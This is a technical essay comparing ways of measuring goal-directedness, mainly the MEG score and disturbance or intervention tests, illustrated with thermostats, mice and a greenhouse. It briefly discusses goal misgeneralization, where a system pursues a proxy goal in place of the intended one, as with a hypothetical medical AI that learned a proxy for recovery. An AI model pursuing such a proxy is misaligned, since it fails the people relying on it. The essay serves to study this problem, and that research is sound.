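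Sometimes the missing variable is something the system can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes instructions. Suppose someone tells a mouse to go left or right, with equal chance, and it always obeys. If the only target variable is where the mouse ends up, the mouse scores zero because it goes each way half the time. If the instruction is also a target variable, the utility function can reward going where instructed, and the mouse scores 0.69. The target must include at least one variable the system affects, but it can also include variables the system can't affect.

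### Coarse and fine variables

The analyst must also choose how finely to measure the target. Suppose she records only whether the room ends up comfortable, meaning at a temperature of exactly 0. The thermostat still scores 1.10. The stuck heater makes the room comfortable half the time, compared with a third for random actions, and its score drops from 1.10 to 0.06. In this example, the coarse variable separates the two devices better than the exact temperature does.

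This works because she put the boundary in the right place. If she records only whether the room ends at 1 degree or above, the thermostat scores 0.55 and the stuck heater scores 0.20. From a cold start, no action brings the room to 1 degree, so the forecaster can only guess the action. Coarsening the target can never raise the score, because any utility function over the coarse variable is also a utility function over the fine one.

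The score also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If the stuck heater has two identical buttons that each add a degree, and it always presses the left one, there are four actions and two of them are equally good. Under linear utilities, its score falls from ln 3 to ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69, although the room's temperature is the same.

### Means and ends

Leaving out a distant goal may not matter if the analyst measures something that leads to it. Under the theorem, for example, a mouse's score for where it ends up can be at least as high as its score for getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate targets pseudo-terminal goals, because the agent appears to pursue them for their own sake.

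Suppose the room's occupant has a 90% chance of being comfortable at 0, 50% at one degree away and 10% at two degrees away. If the target is her comfort, the thermostat scores 1.10. This goal can also be written as a utility function over temperature, with values of 0.9 at 0, 0.5 at ±1 and 0.1 at ±2. The thermostat is optimal for that function too, so it scores 1.10 when the target is temperature. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether it is pursuing comfort or a temperature.

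A system can also score much higher for the means than for the end. The stuck heater makes the occupant comfortable half the time, as often as random actions would, so it scores 0 for comfort. It scores 1.10 for temperature when every utility function of temperature is allowed. A high score for an intermediate variable is therefore no evidence of any particular goal later in the causal chain.

The theorem requires the intermediate variable to block every connection between the system's actions and the final goal, including connections through what the system observes. The original mouse, which sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and always gets it, scores 0.69 for cheese. It scores zero for the side it ends up on, because it goes left half the time and right half the time. The cheese's position affects both where the mouse goes and whether it succeeds there, so the intermediate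 variable has to include the cheese's position as well as the mouse's.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow. This holds if the analyst's description of tomorrow includes everything through which today's actions could affect next week, which may be a lot to measure.

An intervention can distinguish means from ends where the scores can't. If the occupant puts on a thick coat and becomes comfortable only at −1, a device that pursues her comfort and can sense how she feels will start to let the room cool, but one that pursues a temperature won't.

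### Objections about vague and unreachable goals

Because the score depends so much on the analyst's choices, some researchers doubt that it measures a property of the system at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese or any cheese, eating it now or keeping it for later, or just not being hungry. Adding a condition to any goal creates another goal, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin instead of just winning it.

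MEG partly solves this problem, because it can distinguish two goals once the environment offers a choice between them. If the only food available is cheddar, "cheddar" and "any cheese" are the same utility function and get the same score, which is correct because the mouse's behaviour would be the same under either goal. If the mouse can choose between cheddar, brie and an empty corner, and always takes the cheddar, "cheddar" scores 1.10 and "any cheese" scores 0.41.

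The objection still applies, because some condition always remains untested. But the disturbance test has the same problem. In Marken's experiment with the coloured disk, people appeared to be controlling its size until he varied the grey disks around it.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples involve goals that the system can't affect. In one, a mouse searches a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

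MEG is zero in both cases, as it is when the mouse's supposed goal is rain. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the theorem that MEG is zero for goals the system can't affect, but they say that whether it applies to the black hole depends on what "affect" means. The result needn't depend on that, because equal expected utilities are enough to make the score zero, however the analyst draws the causal diagram.

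Their better objection is that zero is the highest score available in such a case, so a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. A thermostat in a power cut still clicks on when the room gets cold, but it scores zero for temperature because its switch has no effect. Its variance ratio would be 1, which is no more informative. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness isn't evidence that a system has no goal.

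Two mice that compete for the same cheese and watch each other pose a further difficulty. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that modelling this soon requires too much computation. An analyst can treat the second mouse as part of the environment if its policy is fixed. But if it adapts to the first mouse, she can't work out what the first would have earned under other policies without knowing how the second would have adapted to them.

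Rajcic and Søgaard treat a goal-directedness score as a description of how well a formal model fits a system. They want researchers to use such measures only where appropriate and to state the assumptions prominently. MacDermott and colleagues take a similar position, saying that MEG measures what evidence a set of variables provides.

### Does the score depend on a frame of reference?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al.) argues more broadly that whether something is an agent depends on a reference frame made up of four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

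One example from Abel and colleagues is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which one can describe as having the goal of doing so. They also cite an early result in inverse reinforcement learning, which showed that a reward function of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers exclude such explanations with additional principles, such as a preference for simplicity or maximum entropy, and Abel and colleagues count these principles as part of the frame.

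The three-action room supports their claim that the answer depends on the frame. The stuck heater's score ranges from 0.02 to 1.10 although its behaviour never changes. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow. The zero reward function is consistent with every policy because it predicts nothing, so MEG gives it a score of zero. An analyst can also choose a utility class before she sees the behaviour and then check whether the best-fitting function predicts behaviour in new situations. Some classes will predict better than others, regardless of which one she chooses.

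The disturbance test also requires the analyst to make choices, but fewer of them. In the three-action room, choosing a variable and a boundary determines the variance ratio, whereas MEG still depends on the utility class.

### Adding beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as known and looks for the goal. McGregor and colleagues let both the goal and the environment that the system "believes" it is in vary, which allows many more explanations. In the room with three possible starts, the dead heater scores only 0.30 under the best utility function of the final temperature. If the analyst may also choose the heater's beliefs, she can always make doing nothing the only optimal policy, by their theorem.

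The explanations that fit a given policy may also have little in common. Classical decision theorems derive a person's utilities from her preferences, and the result is unique apart from simple changes such as rescaling. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour, from which an observer can infer preferences only if the beliefs are already known, and vice versa. They regard the variety of explanations as a strength because it captures Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is a choice. But the same variety gives an analyst who wants to find out what a particular system is trying to do a reason to fix the environment.

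### What behaviour can reveal about a goal

Even with the environment fixed, an agent's behaviour may not be enough to identify its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward function.

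The thermostat in the three-action room could be an agent that prefers 0 and is good at getting it. It could also be an agent that hates 0 and always chooses the worst action by its own standards. Or it could have no preferences and just follow a rule. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the entire policy, so observing it further wouldn't help us choose between these descriptions.

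They show that this could matter a great deal to anyone who wants to act on an agent's preferences. Whatever that person does, some reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour makes their shortfall at least half the largest possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation, which is the usual solution, doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such pair can be used to compute the policy. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives a point for each action the agent takes. These degenerate explanations are therefore always almost as simple as the simplest one available. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from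 its opposite.

They also argue that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture about people. For a thermostat, "keeps the room at 0 and makes no mistakes" is about as short as the thermostat's rule, so simplicity doesn't count for or against the sensible explanation.

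MEG avoids most of the problem by assuming a planner, the soft-optimal policy. It still gives a goal and its opposite the same score, because β can be negative. Giving worse-than-chance policies a negative score would distinguish the two, but only by assuming that systems do better than chance at what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that people must share some of them because they so often agree about one another's preferences.

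A disturbance test can't determine what the thermostat prefers either. But the test's variance ratio is 0 under all three descriptions, so an experimenter can show that the thermostat keeps the room at 0 without deciding which description is right.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

If a measure has to assume a planner, it matters how wrong that assumption can be. Skalse and Abate compare the assumptions that the agent is optimal, that it is Boltzmann-rational, and that it is soft-optimal, meaning that it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, as MEG's forecasting policies do. Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents both choose an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, but a Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it will act perfectly afterwards, so the two behave the same when there is only one decision.

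An observer with unlimited data can be guaranteed to infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, depending on what she assumes about the agent. If she assumes that the agent is optimal, any error in that assumption removes the guarantee. If she assumes Boltzmann rationality, the guarantee holds as long as the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. An ε-greedy agent meets this condition, even though its mistakes follow a different pattern from the one she assumes.

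A stricter requirement is that the inferred reward function rank all policies correctly. The only error this allows in Boltzmann rationality is a wrong value of β, and the only error it allows in the assumption behind MEG is a wrong weight on the bonus for randomness. Narrowing the class of reward functions mostly leaves these results unchanged.

None of the three assumptions is robust to a mistake about how actions affect the environment or how much the agent discounts future rewards. A narrower utility class can help. For instance, if the analyst knows that only one kind of event earns a reward, the discount no longer affects which policy is best. Skalse and Abate also require an exact match. They expect small mistakes to do less damage but leave that case to future work.

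Their results on new environments are directly relevant to disturbances. An inferred reward function that is correct in one environment stays correct if the system starts from different states, as long as the observer knew what the policy does in those states. It may fail if the effects of actions change. Suppose one utility function for the thermostat values closeness to 0, and another is identical except that it values 3 degrees more than 0. From a start of −1 or +1, the device can't reach 3, so both functions fit its behaviour perfectly. If someone installs a stronger heater that can add two degrees at once, the device can go from +1 to 3. Under the first function it should go to 0 instead, and under the second it should go to 3.

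## Do high scores go with resistance to disturbances?

High scores don't reliably go with resistance to disturbances. Some devices get the highest possible MEG score without resisting any disturbance, and others resist every disturbance but score close to zero. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run both methods on the same agents.

Two studies come close to testing this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares an agent's actions with an optimal policy and then changes the agent's environment in controlled ways, but it includes neither a MEG score nor a test for a controlled variable. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) subjects each of 21 trained agents to eight disturbances, including sensor noise, 10% stronger gravity and a push to the torso, but it scores how efficiently the agents interact with their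 environment, not how well a utility function predicts their actions.

### When the weather keeps to a schedule

Suppose a room with its heater off is at 20 degrees in warm weather and 10 degrees in cold weather, and the heater adds 10 degrees. A thermostat turns the heater on whenever the weather is cold, while a timer turns it on every night. Half the observations are from the night and half from the day. The utility function gives one point if the room ends up at 20 degrees and zero otherwise.

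If every night is cold and every day is warm, the two devices do the same thing. Each time, they take the only action that gets the point, so both get the maximum score of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Now suppose that the hour predicts the weather only 90% of the time, so some nights are warm and some days are cold. The thermostat still scores 0.69. The timer is right 90% of the time, so it scores 0.37 if the analyst lists both the hour and the temperature as inputs, the same as the mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time. If the weather is unrelated to the hour, the timer is right half the time and scores zero.

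This is what we want from the measure, but it depends on listing the temperature as an input, which the timer can't sense. In a causal Bayesian network, the only arrow into the timer's switch would come from the clock. If the analyst lists only the clock, the forecaster predicts what a device with the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees would do given only the time. That device would heat at night, because nine nights in ten are cold. The timer always does this, so it scores 0.69 again.

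With only the clock listed, the timer keeps this score as long as the hour and the weather agree more than half the time. The last column of the table gives the timer's variance ratio, with the weather as the disturbance:

| Hour and weather agree | Timer's MEG, both inputs listed | Timer's MEG, clock only | Timer's variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
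| 75% | 0.13 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 50% (unrelated) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The thermostat, with the temperature as its input, has a score of 0.69 and a variance ratio of 0 in every row.

At 75% agreement, the timer makes the room no steadier than leaving the heater off would. An unheated room is always five degrees from its mean, so its variance is 25. With the timer, the room is at its mean of 20 degrees three quarters of the time and ten degrees away the rest of the time, so its variance is also 25. Yet with only the clock listed, the timer still gets the maximum score, because it makes the best possible use of the clock. When the weather is unrelated to the hour, the variance ratio rises to 2 because the timer adds its own swings to those of the weather. Powers's stability factor, which accounts for the device's own swings, would be zero in that case.

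Listing only the clock for the thermostat too would even rank the two devices in the wrong order. At 90% agreement, the thermostat would score 0.37, because it sometimes leaves the heater off at night, which can't be predicted from the clock alone.

The disturbance test can also mislead, as the first row of the table shows. If every night is cold, the timer's variance ratio in ordinary weather is 0, which looks like perfect control. The ratio is informative only when the disturbance is unrelated to anything else the device might be responding to. An experimenter can ensure this by tossing a coin to decide when to open the window.

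MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the conditions of observation, noting that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. Suppose a maze has two wings, each with 100 choices between a path with cheese and a path without. Two mice both always take the path with cheese in the left wing and wander at random in the right wing. The mouse that turns left at the entrance scores about 69, while the one that turns right finds cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, and scores zero.

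Moving the second mouse to the left wing would reveal what it can do there. Disturbance tests have a similar limit. *Ensoul* (2023) describes the test for the controlled variable as a way to study natural and artificial systems, but notes that it identifies only what a system is controlling during a particular task, not everything the system could control.

### A thermostat wired backwards

Suppose an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that it heats in warm weather and stays off in cold weather. The room temperature is then either 30 degrees or 10, and its variance is 100 instead of 25. The variance ratio is 4, so the device amplifies the disturbance.

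The miswired thermostat's MEG for keeping the room at 20 degrees is 0.69, the same as for a correctly wired one. It is the only policy that always misses 20 degrees, so a forecaster who assumes a very negative β predicts every action. MacDermott and colleagues defend this feature by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. A device that chooses the wrong action every time is clearly not choosing at random. MEG is a reasonable test of whether the temperature has something to do with the device's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the device will keep the room at 20 degrees.

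They also describe a signed variant, which makes the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance:

signed MEG(π) = sign( E_π[U] − E_random[U] ) × MEG(π)

E_π[U] is the policy's expected utility and E_random[U] is the expected utility of random actions. The backwards thermostat has a signed score of −0.69 because it never earns the point, while random actions earn it half the time. A device that is right 20% of the time scores −0.19.

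In this room, the signed score and the variance ratio put devices in the same order, provided that the experimenter sets the weather at random and each device makes mistakes equally often in cold and warm weather:

| Right action | MEG | Signed MEG | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.37 | −0.37 | 3.6 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 | 4 |

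High scores can therefore go with resistance to disturbances, but only if the utility function is known, the list of inputs is right, the weather is random, each situation has a single best action, and the score has a sign.

The score's sign does not help when the utility function is unknown. If the analyst allows every function of the room's final temperature, one of them gives a point for any temperature except 20. The backwards thermostat is the best policy for that function, so it scores +0.69, and MEG is the highest score in the class. The same happens whenever a utility class contains the opposite of each of its functions, as it always does when the analyst names only the target variables.

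A variance ratio of 4 doesn't prove that a device is wired backwards either. A correctly wired controller can produce the same ratio if it responds half a cycle late. The experimenter can tell the two apart by slowing the disturbance down. The late controller's ratio will fall towards zero, while the backwards thermostat's will stay at 4.

### When several actions work equally well

Suppose a greenhouse has a vent in each of its four walls, and a controller has to open exactly one. The wind is equally likely to blow from any side. The greenhouse gets too cold if the controller opens the vent facing the wind, but any of the other three keeps the temperature in range.

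A controller that never opens the vent facing the wind is a perfect regulator. If the same vent were always open, the greenhouse would get too cold a quarter of the time. With the controller it never does, so the variance ratio is 0. But the controller's MEG is only ln(4/3), or 0.29, out of a possible ln 4, or 1.39.

The score is low because the forecaster can't tell which of the three good vents the controller will open. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, of the policies with the highest attainable utility, the most random one chooses evenly among equally good actions. The forecaster therefore gives each good vent a one-third chance, only slightly better than the one-quarter chance she would give it by guessing. If 99 of 100 actions were good, a perfect regulator would score 0.01.

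The score of 0.29 is right as a measure of evidence. Random choices would avoid the wind three times out of four, so avoiding it once shows very little. Avoiding it 20 times in a row is strong evidence, because random choices would do so only 0.3% of the time, and the total score rises to 5.8. But the score is misleading as a measure of control, because the greenhouse is just as well protected as it would be if only one vent worked each time. The same effect lowered the known-utility scores in CliffWorld when the goal became larger.

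The controller may have a habit that the utility function doesn't capture, such as always opening the vent directly opposite the wind. This makes its actions perfectly predictable but leaves its score at 0.29, because the habit doesn't affect whether the temperature stays in range. If opening that vent also produced a distinctive temperature, the analyst could record exact temperatures, allow a utility function that favours the distinctive one, and get a score of 1.39. The controller would then look much more goal-directed without protecting the plants any better.

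MEG partly conflicts with Bennett's condition that a system should have many ways of reaching its goal. A system can score higher on MEG by using different means in different circumstances, but when several means would work equally well on the same occasion, each extra one lowers the score.

### Scoring a policy under interventions

The timer gets a high score because MEG uses only the conditions in which the analyst observed it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG under interventions instead, where only a true goal should keep predicting behaviour. They don't work out the method, but the heaters show what it might involve.

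If the analyst sets the weather by tossing a coin and recalculates the scores, the timer now scores zero even if she lists only the clock, because the clock no longer contains information about the weather. The thermostat still scores 0.69.

She might save time by testing only warm nights and cold days, since the two devices differ only then. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a similar distinction to define the kind of change that exposes a proxy goal. Situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal make up a share α of training and a larger share β of what comes afterwards (this β is unrelated to the rationality parameter). The paper mainly considers cases where α is close to zero and β is close to one, and testing only warm nights and cold days sets β to exactly one.

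This goes wrong with the unsigned score. On warm nights and cold days the timer makes the wrong choice every time, so it looks like the backwards thermostat and scores 0.69. If the analyst averages this with its score in ordinary weather, the timer still gets a perfect 0.69. She could instead use the signed score, which averages to zero, or require the forecaster to use the same utility function and rationality parameter in all conditions. The timer is right in half of the conditions, so the forecaster can do no better than guess, and the score is again zero.

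The score still depends on which target variables the analyst chooses. If she includes the hour, she can write a utility function that favours a hotter room at night and a cooler one by day. This function predicts the timer perfectly in any weather, so the score returns to 0.69. The function captures a real effect, since the timer makes the room ten degrees warmer every night than it would otherwise be, but it has nothing to do with keeping the room at 20 degrees.

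Interventions also leave the other mismatches unchanged. The backwards thermostat still makes the worst choice in all weather, and the greenhouse controller still has three good vents to choose from. The stuck heater, which always adds a degree, keeps its perfect score because "hotter is better" predicts its actions whatever anyone does to the room.

Interventional MEG and the disturbance test both require the experimenter to change something so that the cues a system normally relies on no longer coincide with the outcome. In discussing vague goals, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and whether it would go for cheese in another grid. An experimenter could answer both questions by making those changes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems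 that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise goals.

After the same change, interventional MEG measures whether the system chose the action that best serves its supposed goal, while the disturbance test measures whether the variable moved. The two can disagree when the system is too weak to succeed. In severe cold, a heater at full power can't stop the room from getting colder, so its variance ratio is 1, but its MEG would be high because full power is still the best action available. In the greenhouse, the disturbance test does better because its result doesn't depend on how many vents would have worked.

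### Systems that would adapt

A more demanding intervention is to change what the system's actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

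Their main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side of it. The mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it tries to go left, 30% of the time. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this. If it starts going left, that is evidence that it was going right because of the cheese. It should also start going left if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four.

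Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable in a causal diagram a partner called a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. An experimenter can therefore intervene on either kind of variable. Pushing the mouse once changes its position without giving it a chance to adjust its policy. Permanently changing how slippery the ice is changes the mechanism, and the mouse can learn from repeated attempts and adopt a new policy.

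Their procedure holds every variable fixed except two, varies one, and draws an arrow if the other responds. It then makes two further checks wherever one mechanism responds to another, to find out what the system is adapting for:

1. Cut off everything that the supposed goal affects. If the policy still adapts to changes in the mechanism behind the goal, the system isn't pursuing it just as a means to something further on.
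2. Cut off everything that the system's own action affects. If the policy still adapts, it wasn't adapting because of the action's consequences.

The mouse's response to the location of the cheese passes both checks. Its response to the ice fails the first check, because once its position has no effect on whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is. The procedure therefore distinguishes means from ends, which MEG scores often can't do.

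Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents choose optimally after every intervention on a mechanism, and that the experimenter can replace any relationship in the diagram with any other deterministic one. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds agents' decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

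On this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in cold weather. The room from the earlier example would then be 0 degrees in cold weather and 20 in warm weather, for a variance ratio of 4, as if the thermostat were wired backwards. Kenton and colleagues point out that a designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designer does count as an agent. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, they likewise count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer learns.

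The definition therefore puts the thermostat and the timer in the same class, although a disturbance test separates them. Neither device changes its own policy, but its owner might. If the nights became warm and the days cold, the timer's owner would probably reset it. The timer got a high MEG score because its owner had matched it to the weather.

A change in a system's actions doesn't always mean a change in its policy. When Powers doubled the effect of the handle on the cursor, people moved the handle half as far, but a simple feedback loop can do much the same without learning. If the heater with a loop gain of nine becomes twice as powerful, the room settles at about 19.5 degrees instead of 19, and the control signal falls by nearly half, even though the rule connecting the signal to the temperature gap hasn't changed. Reversing the heater's effect is a better test of adaptation because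 no fixed rule of this kind can cope with it.

MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both *Discovering Agents* and the MEG paper, which criticises the earlier work. The MEG paper mainly objects that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can draw the same mouse and cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the *Discovering Agents* procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. MEG gives both versions the same score. The MEG paper also objects that the older procedure gives a yes-or-no answer when agency seems to come in degrees, treats the agent's utility as a variable in the diagram instead of as a hypothesis, and is theoretical and hard to apply.

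*Discovering Agents* partly answers the objection about mechanisms. In repeated trials, it treats an intervention on a mechanism as one that lasts long enough for the system to learn about it, and an ordinary intervention as one that affects a single trial after learning has finished. An experimenter can apply this distinction, but she still has to decide how long to wait, and strictly she would have to wait forever. If she reverses a thermostat's heater, the thermostat will have done nothing about it after an hour. After a week, its owner may have called an electrician, and the system being tested would then include the owner and the electrician.

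The objection that Kenton and colleagues' procedure is impractical is harder to answer, because the procedure requires intervening on every mechanism, including the policy, while MEG requires only the ability to run other policies in the environment. But MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG doesn't necessarily generalise to new conditions, and that the older procedure has an advantage there.

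### What behaviour in one setting can predict about another

An observer who knows exactly how an agent behaves in one environment may still be unable to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much she can predict under three favourable assumptions. The agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world. Its model is "grounded", meaning it is right about the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer can also see the utility that results from each decision, so she doesn't have to guess the agent's goal.

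The agent's model can still be wrong about environments it has never been in. The observer therefore considers every model that fits the data and looks for decisions the agent would not make under any of them. The agent is "weakly predictable" if she can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if she can rule out all but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Each patient has one of two levels of blood pressure, which I'll call A and B in the table below only for brevity:

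| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| All patients | 100% | 40% | 60% |

Treatment 1 is clearly better on average. An AI that always chose it after trying both for a while would follow the only optimal policy, so it would get the maximum MEG score of 0.69.

Now suppose all the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level A. The data don't show how the 60% who weren't already at that level would respond to treatment once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for everyone who was already at level A, but those patients may differ from the others in some hidden way, such as general fitness, so the drug doesn't necessarily make Treatment 1 a better choice than before.

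Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit the original data exactly. In the first, the drug raises the recovery rate with treatment 1 to 80% and lowers the rate with treatment 0 to 20%. In the second, the rates with the drug are 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An AI with the first model would stay with treatment 1, and an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0. If the first model is true, switching will cut the recovery rate from 60% to 20%. Both AIs behaved identically and scored perfectly before the drug arrived, but only one copes with the disturbance.

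Treatment 1 cures all of the patients who were already at level A, who are 40% of the total, and treatment 0 cures half of them, or 20% of the total. In the worst case for treatment 1, it cures none of the remaining 60% and treatment 0 cures them all. Treatment 1 then cures 40% of all patients and treatment 0 cures 80%, a difference of 40 percentage points. In the worst case for treatment 0, it cures 20% and treatment 1 cures 100%, a difference of 80 points. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment is better.

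In general, when the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P(z, success | d) − P(z, success | d*) − (1 − P(z | d*)) > 0

Here z is the value that the intervention imposes, and 1 − P(z | d*) is the share of cases that did not already have that value under d*. With the recovery rates in the example, the left side is 1.5p − 1, where p is the share of patients who were already at level A. The observer can therefore rule out treatment 0 only if p is more than two thirds. An intervention is easier to predict when the value it imposes was already common.

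Weaker assumptions widen the range of possibilities. Each number in the table is the lowest possible advantage of one treatment over the other in the AI's model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the number for the other were above zero.

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are accurate and the goal is recovery | −0.4 | −0.8 |
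| Beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI counts a recovered patient as healthy at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure changes for unknown reasons, and 90% of patients are now at level A | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in some unspecified way | −1 | −1 |

The third row covers an AI that has learned a proxy for the intended goal. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both numbers fall to −1 and she can predict nothing. In the last row, the same is true for any agent and any amount of data from the original environment.

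These results assume that the agent knows about the change and responds optimally according to its model. The timer does neither, so the results don't apply to it, and anyone who knows it is a timer can easily predict its behaviour. For agents that plan ahead, the results show that a perfect score in one environment can't guarantee resistance to a disturbance in another, even if the analyst has the right utility function.

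Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds become tighter when the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has intervened on some of the relevant variables. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes a much stronger assumption, that the observer knows the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of a large set of interventions. In almost all cases, the observer can then work out the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility.

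The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose treatment 1 is known to be better by 0.6 in one setting, and the observer wants to know how the treatments compare in the AI's model of a second setting, where everyone takes the second drug. She tells the AI that a patient comes from the first setting with probability q and otherwise from the second. If the AI switches from treatment 0 to treatment 1 when q passes 40%, the two treatments must be equally good on average at that point. The advantage of treatment 0 in the second setting is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.4, which matches the second of the two models. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 at every value of q.

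## When does optimising a utility function guarantee resistance to disturbances?

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) proved that, for one class of linear systems, a rule that keeps the system stable is optimal for some cost if and only if it does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. A cost is a utility function with the sign reversed, so minimising cost maximises utility.

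Kalman assumed that everything is linear, so doubling the error doubles the action and doubling the action doubles its effect. The rule sets a single action in continuous time, based on an exact measurement of the system's whole state. The quadratic cost adds up squared errors and squared effort, with fixed weights. A controller that minimises such a cost is called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR).

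### The return difference

If we cut a feedback loop where the action enters the system and send in a signal of size 1, the system reacts, the controller responds, and a signal of size L comes back with the opposite sign. The return difference is the signal sent in minus the signal that comes back, which is 1 − (−L) = 1 + L.

With the loop closed again, feedback divides the effect of a disturbance entering at that point by 1 + L. Flach derives this in a tutorial on control theory in *Control with an Eye for Perception*. The heater's loop gain of nine gives it a return difference of ten for slow changes in the weather, so the room's temperature moved by only a tenth of each disturbance.

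When the response comes half a cycle late and adds to the disturbance, L is negative. If L is −½, the return difference is ½ and the disturbance's effect doubles. The variance ratio at any frequency is 1 divided by the square of the return difference, so here it is 4. Kalman's condition, that the return difference is at least 1 in size at every frequency, therefore means the variance ratio never exceeds 1.

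A stable controller can fail this condition. Suppose a motor holds a frictionless cart of mass 1 at a mark by pushing with a force of −(a × position) − (b × speed). Any positive a and b will bring the cart back. At frequency ω, the return difference satisfies

|1 + L|² = [ (a − ω²)² + b²ω² ] / ω⁴

The size of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency only if b² is at least 2a. With a = 1 and b = 2, the rule meets this condition and is optimal for some quadratic cost, meaning one that adds up squared errors and squared effort. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the rule still brings the cart back, but the return difference has size ½ at ω = 1, so gusts at that frequency move the cart twice as far as they would without the motor. No quadratic cost makes this second rule optimal.

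Kalman's theorem covers only stable rules because a controller wired backwards can have a return difference of exactly the same size as a correctly wired one, while driving the variable away from its reference value.

A system that meets the condition also tolerates some changes in the loop itself. According to *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR*, an LQR stays stable if its actions become half as strong or any amount stronger, or if they lag by up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. But Holmberg, in *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"*, discusses an example in which an arbitrarily small change in the controlled system makes an LQR unstable. When a controller sets several actions at once, the frequency condition alone no longer identifies the optimal rules, and Fujii and Narazaki (1984) add a geometric condition.

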